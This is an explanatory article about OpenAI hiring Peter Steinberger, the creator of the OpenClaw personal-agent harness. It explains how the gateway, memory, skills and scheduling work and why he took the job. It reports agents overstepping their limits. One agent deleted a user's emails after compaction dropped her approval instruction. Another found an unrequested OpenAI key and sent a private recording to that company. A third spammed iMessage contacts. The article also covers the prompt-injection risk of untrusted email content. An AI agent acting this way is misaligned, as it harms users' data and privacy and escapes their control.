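# OpenAI's hiring of OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger to build personal agents

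## What OpenAI announced in February 2026

Peter Steinberger is an Austrian software developer who created OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) to a person's mail, messaging apps and computer so that the model can carry out tasks with them. In February 2026, when OpenClaw was less than three months old, he joined OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to build similar software for the general public. Steinberger and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both said that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open source, so that anyone could still read, use and change its code.

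Shortly before the announcement, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks to hire Steinberger and "a handful of other people" who helped to maintain OpenClaw. Citing two people directly involved, it said that the talks also covered a foundation to run the project. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI in Advanced Talks to Hire OpenClaw Founder, Team*, Steinberger had not yet made a final decision on any offer. Meta was also trying to recruit him.

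### The two posts

Steinberger announced his decision in a short post on his website. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) dates the post to Saturday 14 February. He wrote that he was joining OpenAI "to work on bringing agents to everyone" and that OpenClaw would "move to a foundation and stay open and independent". He was still working on establishing the foundation. He wanted it to support "even more models and companies", so he did not intend OpenClaw to be a project for OpenAI alone. He added that OpenAI already sponsored OpenClaw and had made "strong commitments" that would let him spend time on the project, but he did not say what those commitments were.

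Altman followed on Sunday 15 February with two short paragraphs on X, which Tsai (2026) reproduced in full in *OpenClaw Developer Joins OpenAI*. In the first, he wrote that Steinberger was joining "to drive the next generation of personal agents" and had many ideas about very smart agents that interact with one another on people's behalf. He added, "We expect this will quickly become core to our product offerings." In the second, he wrote that OpenClaw would become an open-source project housed in a foundation and that OpenAI would "continue to support" it. His reason was that the future would be "extremely multi-agent" and OpenAI wanted to support open source as part of it.

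When Altman said he expected "this" to become core to OpenAI's products, he probably meant Steinberger's work on personal agents. The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents* interprets it that way, and Altman had not yet mentioned OpenClaw. His forecast therefore concerns products that OpenAI would build, and he gave no timing beyond "quickly".

"Independent" was Steinberger's word. Altman promised a foundation, an open-source project and continued support, but the project could still depend heavily on a single sponsor. Support might mean money, engineers' time, free use of OpenAI's models or some mixture, and Altman did not specify an amount or duration. Neither man said who would sit on the foundation's board or how it would make decisions, and neither mentioned the other maintainers whom The Information had reported OpenAI was pursuing.

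Much of the press reported that Steinberger would lead OpenAI's work on personal agents. *OpenAI ropes in OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger to lead personal agent push* (Padmanabhan, 2026) has a typical headline, but its text describes him as helping to "drive" that work, which is much closer to what Altman wrote. "Drive" could describe the head of a division or a single influential engineer. Steinberger's own verb was "work on". Neither man's post gives him a title, a team or a place in the company's hierarchy, so the more exact job descriptions circulating online have no basis in what the two men announced.

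### A hire, at an unknown price

OpenAI announced that it had hired a person, and neither post mentions the purchase of a company or a codebase. Some coverage blurred this. Engadget's *OpenAI has hired the developer behind AI agent OpenClaw* said that OpenAI had "absorbed" OpenClaw by hiring its developer, although it also quoted the promise of an independent foundation. The headline of Reuters' *OpenClaw founder Steinberger joins OpenAI, open-source bot becomes foundation* (2026) presented the planned foundation as already under way. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) was more exact on the day, writing that Steinberger planned to transfer ownership of OpenClaw to a new independent foundation, which would mean that ownership was never going to pass to OpenAI.

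A company has less to buy when software is open source, because the licence already lets anyone use, copy, change and pass on the code under stated conditions. OpenAI or Meta could have built on OpenClaw's code without hiring anybody. But whoever runs the project still controls, in practice, its name, the official copy that users download, and which proposed changes go into the next version. A foundation would control these, which is why its independence matters even though the code is free.

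OpenAI gained Steinberger's knowledge and working hours and, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hires OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger in push toward autonomous agents* (2026), credibility with developers who prefer open tools. One commenter on Tsai's post called the move a classic publicity hire. Another suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep the project from a competitor. A third thought that Steinberger had had a clever insight about how little machinery a language model needs around it, and that one more such idea would repay almost any salary. These are outsiders' guesses, and all three could be true. SiliconANGLE also raised the concern that Steinberger would have less attention for OpenClaw, but largely set it aside because Altman had pledged support. That seems a little generous, since sponsorship does not replace a lead developer's time, and the only assurance about his time came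 from Steinberger himself.

Nobody disclosed the terms. The estimates that appeared in the press are so far apart that they tell the reader very little:

- Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, guessed at a six-figure-plus offer.
- In Entrepreneur's *He Built a Viral AI Assistant As a Weekend Side Project*, an unnamed source put the package at well under $1 billion.
- Engadget repeated a report that OpenAI and Meta had both made offers in the "billions", and credited it to one outlet, Implicator.ai.

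The reported sums range from six figures to billions of dollars, which could be a ten-thousandfold difference. The "billions" claim is the weakest because Engadget added no evidence of its own and Entrepreneur's source contradicts it, at least on what OpenAI paid. Reports may also confuse what the offers were for. Steinberger discussed them on Lex Fridman's podcast shortly before he decided. Tsai, linking to that conversation, called them "acquisition offers", while Heath (2026), in *How did Meta lose the ClawFather?*, described them as two job offers. A bid for a company and a salary for an engineer are very different sums, so a report that mixes them up could be far off. Heath's sources said Meta had offered more money than OpenAI but gave no figures. Both companies wanted him and he chose OpenAI, but the price is not public.

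### What a personal agent is

Neither post explains what an agent is. An agent is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict, piece by piece, how a given text will continue. Given a question, the model can produce an answer, but it cannot open a mailbox or press a button on a web page on its own, because it only produces text.

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with tools, step by step, towards a goal. SiliconANGLE describes the basic arrangement as a model embedded in a loop, with access to tools and memory. People used OpenClaw, for example, to check in for flights. The user sends a message asking the agent to check in for tomorrow's flight. A surrounding program passes that message to the model, along with a list of available tools (search the mail, open a web page, fill in a form) and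 stored notes about the user. The model responds with a request, in a fixed format, to search the mail for a booking. The program runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, which now has the booking code and requests the airline's web page. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request.

OpenClaw is a harness, the surrounding program that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions. It contains no language model of its own, so Steinberger could speak of supporting more models and more companies, and an OpenClaw user can be a paying customer of one of OpenAI's competitors. The harness also determines how much damage a mistake can do. A model with only a calculator can get a sum wrong, while one with a mailbox, a browser and a computer's command line can delete files or write to strangers. Much of the security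 argument about OpenClaw starts from the fact that whatever the tools bring back, such as an email from someone the user has never met, enters the same stream of text as the user's own request.

OpenAI hired Steinberger to build personal agents, which are AI agents that each act for one person across that person's mail, calendar, accounts and devices. Many agents have a narrower job. A coding agent, for instance, may work inside one folder. A personal agent is useful roughly in proportion to how much of someone's life it can reach, and its users may not be able to tell from a log what it has done.

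Running an agent costs money because companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots do because the harness may send the model the full text again at every step. If the instructions, tool descriptions and notes come to 10,000 tokens and each step adds another 1,000, the model reads 10,000 tokens at the first step and 29,000 at the twentieth, or 390,000 in all. A single question with the same preamble would take 10,000. Sellers often charge less for text that the model has already processed, which narrows the difference in cost. Cawley (2026), in *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*, reported that Steinberger claimed in October to have used that much in one month, at OpenAI's expense. No household will come near that figure, but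 it suggests how much cheaper tokens would have to become, or how much more sparingly agents would have to use them, before everyone could use agents as a heavy user does.

Accounts of OpenClaw's success often mention its GitHub stars. GitHub is the website where most open-source projects keep their code, and a star is a bookmark that any account holder can give a project with one click. OpenClaw had 196,000 stars by 15 February, according to Willison. Engadget, again following Implicator.ai, reported that the stars and the project's two million weekly visitors had attracted the bidders more than the code had. Stars measure attention, but they are a poor guide to how many people used OpenClaw because someone can star a program without ever installing it. They also don't show whether the program was safe.

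### Where opinions divide

Steinberger thought a large laboratory offered the fastest way to build an agent that "even my mum can use", and that such an agent would need much more thought about safety than OpenClaw had received. Altman is betting on many agents that deal with one another, with OpenAI's products built around them. Security specialists object to OpenClaw's basic design. In the week of the hire, Mijares Torres reported their warning that it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world, a combination one researcher called the "lethal trifecta". She also reported that one user's agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after he gave it access to iMessage. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, argues for open agent software in every company.

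These positions overlap more than they first appear to. Steinberger acknowledged much of the safety problem in his announcement, and Altman and Nvidia both publicly support open source. They differ on factual questions that were still open in February: whether OpenClaw could stay independent of a sponsor that employed its creator, what OpenAI would build with him, and whether anyone could make a personal agent safe enough for people who never look at its settings.

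## How OpenClaw works and how it grew

OpenClaw is a self-hosted agent, meaning its harness runs on a machine the user controls, such as a laptop or a spare Mac mini, even if the language model runs in a company's data centre. Suppose a user with OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home sends it a WhatsApp message from the train, asking it to check in for tomorrow's flight and take an aisle seat if there is one. The steps below follow OpenClaw's documentation and show what each part of the software does.

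### From WhatsApp to the model

The message arrives at the gateway, the OpenClaw process that connects messaging apps, the model, the tools and stored state. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a single gateway runs continuously on the machine and holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and a web chat page. The user's phone and other computers can also connect to it as "nodes", which let the agent use their cameras, screens or location. A new device normally needs the user's approval. For WhatsApp, the gateway works much like WhatsApp Web in a browser. It must be able to read incoming messages and send replies from the account the user linked. If that is the user's own account and not a spare number, the gateway can probably also read the user's chats with other people.

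The gateway then assigns the message to a session, a conversation with its own stored history. OpenClaw's *Session management* says that, by default, direct messages from every app go into one shared session, while each group chat gets its own. The traveller can start on WhatsApp and continue in Telegram without explaining the trip again. This works well for one person, but if several people can message the same agent, they share its context too. The documentation warns that one person could then see another's private messages unless the owner changes a setting. To route messages, the gateway needs to read the sender's identity and the stored conversation.

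Each session handles one run at a time. Without a rule like this, two runs could fill in the same airline form at once. If the traveller writes again to ask for a window seat instead, the new message is queued, redirects the current run or interrupts it, depending on another setting.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so before each call OpenClaw has to put together everything the model will need. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, this includes OpenClaw's standard instructions, a list of available skills, certain files from the agent's workspace (its folder on disk) and any settings for this particular run. OpenClaw also includes the conversation so far. For the flight, the useful parts might be a frequent-flyer number and a note that the user prefers aisle seats. freeCodeCamp's guide to building an OpenClaw agent calls this assembly the most consequential engineering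 decision in any such system, which seems right, since the model can't use a preference that isn't included in the call.

Unless the user runs a model locally, OpenClaw sends the whole package over the internet at every step to the model's provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. "Self-hosted" is a slightly misleading term because the files and the gateway are on the user's own machine, but the provider receives a copy of whatever the model reads.

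### The tools that check in for the flight

The model now starts calling tools, and OpenClaw checks that each call fits the tool's definition before running it. A screenshot from 1 February in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (Willison, 2026) shows that the agent in one ordinary installation had tools to read, write and edit files, run commands in the computer's shell (its text command line), search the web, fetch pages and control a browser.

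A shell command can be enough to reach the mailbox. Another screenshot on Willison's page shows an agent searching a user's Gmail with gog, a command-line program. With that arrangement, the check-in might need the following:

| Step | What the agent must be able to read | What it must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find the booking | The user's mailbox | Run a mail program from the shell |
| Open the check-in page | The booking code and the airline's website | Control a browser |
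| Choose a seat and confirm | The seat map, the user's preferences and perhaps passport details | Fill in and submit a form in the user's name |
| Keep the boarding pass | The airline's download | Write a file to disk |
| Report back | The results of the earlier steps | Send a WhatsApp message |

These permissions allow much more than the errand requires. An agent that can search mail through a shell can usually delete it too, and one that can choose a seat in a browser may be able to cancel the flight. Users can reduce the risk with approval settings, which make the agent wait for approval before it runs a command. The wait doesn't count toward the run's time limit, which by default is 48 hours for each model OpenClaw tries.

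The gateway sends the model's final answer back to the WhatsApp chat. OpenClaw removes duplicate confirmations and reports an error if the model has produced nothing after several attempts. But the message announcing seat 14C is text from a language model, so the boarding pass is better evidence that the check-in worked.

### Memory in plain files

The aisle-seat preference came from a text file. OpenClaw keeps an agent's long-term memory in Markdown, plain text with a few simple formatting marks, and the user can open and correct the files in any text editor. According to the documentation, the model retains only what has been saved to disk.

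OpenClaw loads two files at the start of a session. USER.md holds stable preferences and facts about the person, and MEMORY.md holds lasting decisions and other facts. Daily notes, one file per date, hold the running detail. Today's and yesterday's notes load when the user starts a fresh conversation with a reset command, and the agent has to search for anything older. The search can match meaning as well as exact words, so "the Lisbon trip" might turn up a note about a flight to Portugal. By default it uses OpenAI's embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a passage is about), but the user can choose another supplier or a local program.

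If MEMORY.md grows too long, OpenClaw leaves the file intact but gives the model a shortened copy, so a fact can be on disk but missing from the conversation. A background process that OpenClaw calls "dreaming" is meant to keep the file useful. It scores items in the short-term notes, partly by how often the agent has retrieved them, and copies those that score high enough into MEMORY.md. It leaves out material from untrusted sources and writes a diary of its changes for the user to review.

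Long conversations cause a different problem. A model can take in only so much text at once, so OpenClaw eventually replaces older messages with a summary, a step programmers call compaction. In February, Summer Yue, an OpenClaw user, described telling her agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. Her large inbox triggered compaction, the summary left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

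OpenClaw now runs a silent extra turn before compaction, in which the model can save important facts to its files. This should help with forgotten facts but less with rules, because a saved note such as "ask before deleting" is only text that the model reads. According to the documentation, users should rely on approval settings and sandboxing (running the agent's tools in an isolated environment) for anything they need to enforce.

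### Skills, and which copy wins

The agent may also need to know how a particular airline's website works. It can get this from a skill, a folder containing a SKILL.md file with instructions for a specific task. The file begins with a name and a one-line description. A skill can also list requirements, such as a program or an operating system, and OpenClaw hides the skill if the machine doesn't meet them.

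To save space, OpenClaw gives the model only each available skill's name, description and location. The model can open the full instructions when a task seems to match. OpenClaw's skills guide gives the exact cost of the list in characters:

total = 195 + the sum, over all skills, of (97 + the length of the name, description and location)

If those three fields average 150 characters in total per skill, 30 skills take up 195 + 30 × 247 = 7,605 characters. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 1,900 tokens, which the model has to process again at each step of every task.

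Two skills may have the same name, so OpenClaw needs an order of precedence. The guide, in a version from before OpenClaw 2.0, ranked six locations from highest to lowest:

1. the skills folder in the agent's own workspace
2. the project's agent-skills folder, also inside the workspace
3. the user's personal folder, which all agents on the machine share
4. a managed folder that OpenClaw keeps for the whole machine
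5. the skills that come with OpenClaw
6. any extra folders the user has named in the settings

The order lets a user improve a built-in skill without changing the original, because the copy in the workspace takes precedence. The standard install command also uses the workspace for skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, where people publish skills for others to install. A stranger's skill can therefore replace a built-in one of the same name. The guide tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them first, though many people will presumably not do so. Owners can separately restrict which skills an agent may use, but the default is no restriction.

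Agents can also write skills through Skill Workshop, an experimental add-on that turns procedures that worked into new skill files. In the same version of the guide, it was off by default, and users could set it to require their approval for each new skill.

### Work that starts without a message

Airlines often open check-in a day before departure, so the traveller might prefer to ask the agent a week ahead. OpenClaw's *Automations* describes a scheduler for such requests. The agent's owner can create a job for a given time, and the gateway stores it, wakes the agent at that time and can deliver the result to a chat. A one-off job can delete itself afterwards. Other events can also start the agent, such as a new Gmail message or a signal from another web service. An airline's email about a gate change could start the agent before the traveller had seen it.

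According to OpenClaw's earlier scheduling guide, the scheduler runs in the gateway, not in the model. This helps explain how an agent can seem to act on its own initiative. The model does nothing between calls. When a timer goes off or an event comes in, the gateway calls the model with a prompt that someone wrote earlier, and the model then chooses what to do.

The most open-ended version of this used to be the "heartbeat". By default, OpenClaw started a turn in the user's main conversation every 30 minutes, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, so that the model could look for anything that needed attention. Users could give the model a checklist in a file. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the heartbeat is now an ordinary scheduled job. A new installation gets one, named "Proactive check", which also runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider suggests a different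 interval. If the model finds nothing to report, it returns a set phrase that the gateway discards, so the user sees nothing.

The user still pays for those silent checks. One check every half hour makes 48 a day, so with a preamble of 10,000 tokens the model would read 480,000 tokens a day before it did anything useful. The real figure could be higher because the checks run in the main conversation, and the model may have to read that history too.

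Willison considered scheduling one of two "killer" features of this kind of software, along with controlling one's own computer from a phone. When Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork, its general-purpose agent, in late February, he noticed that they ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open. OpenClaw has a similar limit, because its gateway can't start tasks while the laptop running it is asleep. This helps explain why users bought small computers to leave switched on. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who bought a Mac mini for this purpose, reported that the shop's staff were confused by how fast the machines were selling.

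### Choosing the model

None of these parts depends on a particular company's model. In the OpenClaw guide from E2B, which offers sandboxes for running agents, one line of configuration sets the default model to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Changing the provider and model name in that line switches the agent to a competitor's model, with the same memory and skills. In a chat, the user can type "/new" and a model's name to start a new conversation with that model. Scheduled jobs can also have their own models, so a cheap one might do the half-hourly checks while an expensive one handles travel.

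The user can also list fallback models, which OpenClaw tries if the preferred one fails or takes too long, so a single task may use models from two companies. OpenClaw treats the models as interchangeable, but they differ in price and ability, and probably in how likely they are to follow an instruction hidden in an email. Two OpenClaw users may therefore have agents that behave quite differently.

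### Five names in ten weeks

OpenClaw began as a much smaller project called Warelay, a command-line "WhatsApp Relay" that first appeared on 24 November 2025. By the next day its description mentioned automatic replies. The 24 November date comes from Willison, who in May used the Git history, the dated record of every change to the code, to recover each title the project had used in its README, the introductory file on its GitHub page. Willison had earlier dated the first commit, or saved change, to 25 November.

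On 3 December it became CLAWDIS, a "WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents", and five days later the description also included Telegram. On 19 December the description changed to "Personal AI Assistant". In 25 days, its author had gone from describing the project as a message relay to describing it as a personal agent. The name changed to CLAWDBOT on 4 January 2026 and was recapitalized as Clawdbot on 10 January.

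Steinberger had developed the software from his own assistant, Clawd, whose name was a play on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. After Anthropic made a trademark complaint, he renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January, keeping the lobster theme. He didn't much like how that sounded, and on 30 January he renamed it OpenClaw.

The same week, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network where AI agents could post and reply to one another. Many of its first members ran on Steinberger's software. Some readers thought the posts showed machines conspiring against their makers. Willison told The New York Times that most of it was "complete slop" and that the bots were replaying science fiction from their training data. But he also thought Moltbook showed how much more capable agents had become within a few months, and how much people wanted this kind of digital assistant.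 One bot described learning to operate its owner's phone.

### What the growth figures count

OpenClaw had more than 114,000 GitHub stars at the end of January, when it was two months old. By 15 February, the day after Steinberger announced his move, it had 196,000, and Willison also counted 10,000 commits from 600 contributors. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks (copies of the code that other people make under their own accounts). The project gained about 5,000 stars a day in the first half of February and about 3,400 a day over the next two weeks. Growth was still very fast, but it had probably peaked before or around the time of the hire.

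It is hard to say what set this off. DeepLearning.AI's *Agents Unleashed* notes a post about the project in late January on Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers. Moltbook and two name changes came within days of the post, and each brought more publicity. Shares in Raspberry Pi, which makes very small, cheap computers, rose as much as 42 per cent in a record two-day rally in February amid talk of running OpenClaw on its machines. Traders told Reuters that the cause of the rally was unclear, and Reuters also noted that the company's chief executive had just bought shares.

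Karpathy began using "claws" as a general word for such agents, and Willison thought it was becoming the standard term. Other projects soon appeared with similar names, including NanoClaw, a rival with a core of about 4,000 lines of code, and Nvidia's NemoClaw. OpenClaw's star count doesn't measure this kind of influence, since someone who runs NanoClaw may never visit OpenClaw's page.

Downloads, like stars, are an imperfect measure of use. The project published 106 releases in its first 230 days, so one person who installed every release would account for 106 downloads. Automated systems that download a new copy for each test add more. Someone who tried the program once and gave up counts as much as someone who has used it every day since. The number of gateways doing useful work in a given week would measure use directly, but no one company is well placed to count them, because people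 run gateways on their own machines and choose their own model providers.

OpenClaw credited 933 contributors with its release of 30 August, six months after Steinberger took a job at OpenAI. Of those contributors, 569 were credited for the first time. The release included more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), roughly half of all those the project had ever accepted. Agents probably wrote much of the code, so the number of changes is a weaker sign of human effort than it once would have been.

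### What changed in OpenClaw 2.0

That release was OpenClaw 2.0, or version 2026.8.1. The team had been publishing a new version about every two days, then went nearly seven weeks without one. TechSpot identifies the writer of the announcement, "OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally", as the project's community manager, Hannes Rudolph. He explained the title by saying that the team had wanted only to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, but couldn't do either properly without reworking nearly everything else.

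The installer can now use what a new user already has, whether that is a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an API key (a code that lets a program use a paid service) or a model on their own computer. The team removed many configuration choices and postponed others, so new users start their first conversation sooner and finish the setup by talking to the agent. Before this, even admirers such as Willison remarked on how difficult it was to get OpenClaw running.

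The rebuilt browser app opens to a conversation, and users can also reopen earlier work or watch a task as it runs. Its incognito mode keeps a conversation off OpenClaw's own disk storage and deletes it within 24 hours. However, the model's provider still receives the text, the agent can still save files, and if the agent runs on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex writes the user's messages to a log that OpenClaw can't turn off.

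Rudolph gave two examples of what an ordinary person might do with the new version. In one, the agent watches an inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. In the other, the user's brother asks by iMessage which iPad the user bought for their father, and the agent finds the receipt in the user's email and answers him. Rudolph presented the iPad errand as a natural next step. It is hardly more work for the user, but it requires much more access, because the agent has to search private mail and send something from it to another person, instead of reading one inbox and writing only to its owner.

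The largest addition was shared cloud sessions, which Rudolph called "multiplayer" and InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) put in its headline. Several people can now work with one agent in the same conversation, or one can hand a half-finished task to another without losing what the agent has learned. The OpenClaw team had wanted this for its own work on the release. OpenClaw records who started each shared task separately from who is responsible for it now, so handing over a task does not automatically transfer the right to publish or archive it. In a family planning a trip, one person could start the check-in and another could finish it, but they would be sharing an agent that may have access to one person's mail and passwords. Security reviewers complained that 2.0 had made OpenClaw easier to install without making its default settings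 safe.

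## Steinberger's case for joining a large laboratory

According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger planned to concentrate on OpenClaw's security until he could recommend the program to his mother, and only then make it easier to install. He said slower growth would help, because people were expecting "inhuman things from a single human being". The episode came out on 12 February, and that weekend he announced that he would join OpenAI to build an agent his mother could use.

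Steinberger had already run a company and retired, and he didn't want to do either again. This was a major part of his argument for joining a large laboratory, meaning a company that trains its own advanced language models.

### Thirteen years of PDFs

Steinberger grew up in rural Austria. According to Roytburg, he became interested in computers at 14, when a summer guest showed him a PC. He studied software engineering and taught mobile development at the Vienna University of Technology. He also worked in Silicon Valley as a senior engineer on iPhone and iPad software.

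Steinberger's company, PSPDFKit, began in 2010 or 2011, when he was helping a friend display a PDF on an iPad and found that the existing tools did it badly. He had six months to fill while he waited for a US work visa, so he wrote his own. PSPDFKit became a component that other companies build into their apps so that people can open and mark up documents. Steinberger listed Dropbox, Box and IBM among its customers in *A New Beginning*.

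PSPDFKit took no outside money for about a decade. In October 2021 the New York investment firm Insight Partners (2021) announced that it was leading an investment of more than €100 million (about $116 million) to pay for growth and acquisitions. It said nearly a billion people used PSPDFKit, although most would have known only the app that contained it. PSPDFKit (2021) expected the deal to close by the end of that year.

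Press accounts often treat the €100 million investment as Steinberger's personal fortune. Vindobona's *From Vienna to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that he sold the company for around €100 million in 2021, and Roytburg reports a €100 million "exit" in 2023. Steinberger wrote in *Finding My Spark Again* that he sold his shares and that Insight acquired the majority. The €100 million was therefore the size of the whole investment. His part of it is not public, but it was evidently enough for him to stop working. He told Fridman that more money brings diminishing returns and that he had set up a charitable foundation, so his claim that he didn't choose OpenAI for the money is at least plausible.

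Steinberger often says that he gave PSPDFKit 13 years. Only about 11 years passed between 2010 and the Insight deal, so he may be counting earlier work or time he spent handing over. He blamed his burnout mostly on "people stuff", meaning conflicts with his co-founders and tense situations with customers. He had spent two years making himself unnecessary before he left. Daniel Saidi, who attended a talk Steinberger gave about the sale, said that Steinberger felt he was losing control as more people joined and struggled to separate his identity from the company's.

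Afterwards he found that he could no longer write code. He bought a one-way ticket to Madrid and tried to catch up on the life he thought he had missed. He doesn't recommend it. He told Fridman that people with nothing to look forward to get bored and look for stimulation elsewhere, perhaps in drugs, and that this gets boring too.

### An hour's work in November

Steinberger started programming again in April 2025 with a tool for analysing Twitter. Roytburg writes that Steinberger found AI could now handle the repetitive parts of coding, which left him the parts he enjoyed. He had spent his career on Apple's systems, but he could now work in languages he barely knew because an AI agent supplied the syntax. By January 2026 he was running four to ten coding agents at once. He made at least 6,600 commits that month, or more than 200 a day.

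He had wanted a personal assistant since that April. In one early experiment, he loaded his WhatsApp messages into GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that could take in very long texts, and asked what made a particular friendship meaningful. He sent the answers to his friends, and some of them teared up. He dropped the idea because he assumed the big laboratories would all build personal assistants. By November they still hadn't, so he spent about an hour connecting WhatsApp to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

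Soon afterwards, on a trip to Marrakesh, he absent-mindedly sent the assistant a voice message about a restaurant, though he had given it no way to handle audio. The agent inspected the file, worked out its format, converted it, found an OpenAI key on his computer and used it to send the recording to OpenAI for transcription. Then it answered his question. Steinberger describes this as the moment he understood what he had made. A security specialist might object that the agent had used a credential nobody told it to use and had sent a private recording to another company.

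### The argument

Steinberger never set out his reasoning formally, but his announcement and the podcast together give something like this:

1. He wants ordinary people, including his mother, to have a personal agent, and he wants it to happen soon.
2. Such an agent needs much broader changes than he had made to OpenClaw, more thought about safety, and access to the newest models and research.
3. He could found a company to build it, but he has already run one for 13 years and doesn't want to run another.
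4. A large laboratory has the models and the research, and it can reach many people, so joining one is the fastest route.
5. OpenClaw can stay open source in the meantime.

Some evidence supports the first two premises. Steinberger installed OpenClaw on the Windows computer of an Austrian friend who wasn't technical, and paid for a Claude subscription at about $100 a month. Within days the friend was building small tools, and he upgraded to the $200 plan himself. Then Anthropic blocked the friend because its rules didn't allow him to use the subscription that way, and he switched to a $10 plan from MiniMax, a Chinese company. Steinberger took the episode as proof that people outside programming wanted an agent, though it involved only one friend, and OpenClaw's creator had set it up for him. The episode also shows that an independent developer has little control over whether the product keeps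 working, because the company that supplies the model can change who may use it and at what price.

The third premise is the most personal and probably the hardest to dispute. Steinberger's account of PSPDFKit suggests why letting someone else run the company while he wrote code didn't appeal to him. He had hired managers there too, and the conflicts that wore him down were between people at the top.

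### The offers he declined

Steinberger said every big venture capital firm was trying to get 15 minutes with him. When Fridman suggested that he could raise hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions, he didn't disagree. A company would have given him control, staff and money for a great deal of computing. He objected partly because it would take him away from the work he enjoyed, and partly because he foresaw a conflict of interest. For example, if the company sold a workplace version of OpenClaw and a volunteer offered the free version an audit log (a record of everything the agent had done), he would have a reason to refuse it, because businesses pay for audit logs.

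This is a good objection, and the audit log may be a better example than he intended, because it is also a safety feature. But joining OpenAI doesn't obviously remove the conflict. OpenAI sells agents too, and Steinberger now has to decide whether a good idea belongs in its products or in OpenClaw. He told Fridman that some of his ideas belonged in OpenClaw and that others would fit better somewhere with "the latest toys". Although a foundation can protect OpenClaw's existing code, it can't make Steinberger contribute his new ideas to the project.

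Steinberger could also have carried on alone, which would have kept OpenClaw equally distant from every model supplier and let him continue a life he said he liked. On the podcast, he said OpenClaw was costing him between $10,000 and $20,000 a month. Roytburg puts the loss at up to $10,000 and attributes it to the server, but Steinberger explained that he was passing all the project's sponsorship money on to the smaller open-source projects it relies on, except Slack, which he thought could manage without him. The loss was therefore partly his choice. He called it "fine" and expected to reduce it, and OpenAI was already helping a little with tokens.

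He worried more about long-term funding. He doubted that donations would ever support a project of OpenClaw's size, and he cited Tailwind, a popular toolkit for designing websites. He said the company behind it had cut 75 per cent of its employees because people now had AI agents use the toolkit for them and no longer visited the website where the company found its customers. He considered a licence restricting commercial use, but thought it would be difficult with so many contributors, and he liked OpenClaw being free without conditions.

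Steinberger also found working alone exhausting. He had a backlog of perhaps 3,000 proposed changes. During the renaming in January, people promoting cryptocurrency briefly hijacked his accounts, and he was handling the legal and security work himself. He told Fridman that he had been close to crying and had nearly deleted the project.

That left the laboratories, and Meta and OpenAI interested him most. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, contacted him on WhatsApp. Steinberger suggested talking immediately, but Zuckerberg asked for ten minutes to finish some code. They spent about ten minutes arguing over whether Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex was better. Zuckerberg used OpenClaw for most of a week and sent back praise, complaints and funny stories, which Steinberger described as about the biggest compliment a developer can get.

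He said he didn't get the same from OpenAI. He liked Altman, whom he found thoughtful, but he knew nobody at the company. OpenAI showed him unreleased work and tempted him with computing power. A confidentiality agreement prevented him from saying how much, but he hinted at it by mentioning OpenAI's deal with Cerebras, whose chips run language models unusually fast. The offer suited him well because he had complained that he could do more if his agents were faster.

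He said he would join either company only if OpenClaw stayed open source, and he suggested an arrangement like the one between Chrome and Chromium. Google builds its Chrome browser from Chromium, which is open-source code. Microsoft and others use Chromium too, but Google has always led its development. A similar arrangement for OpenClaw would therefore have allowed much more company influence than the "open and independent" foundation he promised a few days later. He expected people to accuse him of selling out anyway, and Roytburg reports that critics did ask whether he had.

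### Leaving Europe

Until then Steinberger had divided his time between Vienna and London. In remarks circulating on X by 17 February, he said that most people in the United States were enthusiastic about his work, while "In Europe, I get insulted, people scream REGULATION and RESPONSIBILITY." He said that if he founded a company in Europe, he would have to struggle with investment protection laws, employee rights and labour regulations. He added that most people at OpenAI worked six or seven days a week and were paid accordingly, which would be illegal in Europe.

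The last claim is too strong, because EU law doesn't prohibit six-day weeks. It generally limits the working week to an average of 48 hours and requires a weekly day of rest, but countries can make exceptions for senior staff or let employees opt out of the 48-hour limit. Britain, where he was living part of the time, has left the EU and has such an opt-out.

Some Europeans blamed Europe for losing him. Tech.eu's *Austrian creator of viral OpenClaw joins OpenAI* (2026) quotes three commentators, none of whom defended the rules he had complained about. One, a fellow Austrian, wondered whether any European company had made a counter-offer. Another regretted that American technology companies swallow every promising start-up. The third sided with Steinberger and blamed bureaucracy, saying that European leaders were still "aligning on a process" while American chief executives called him personally.

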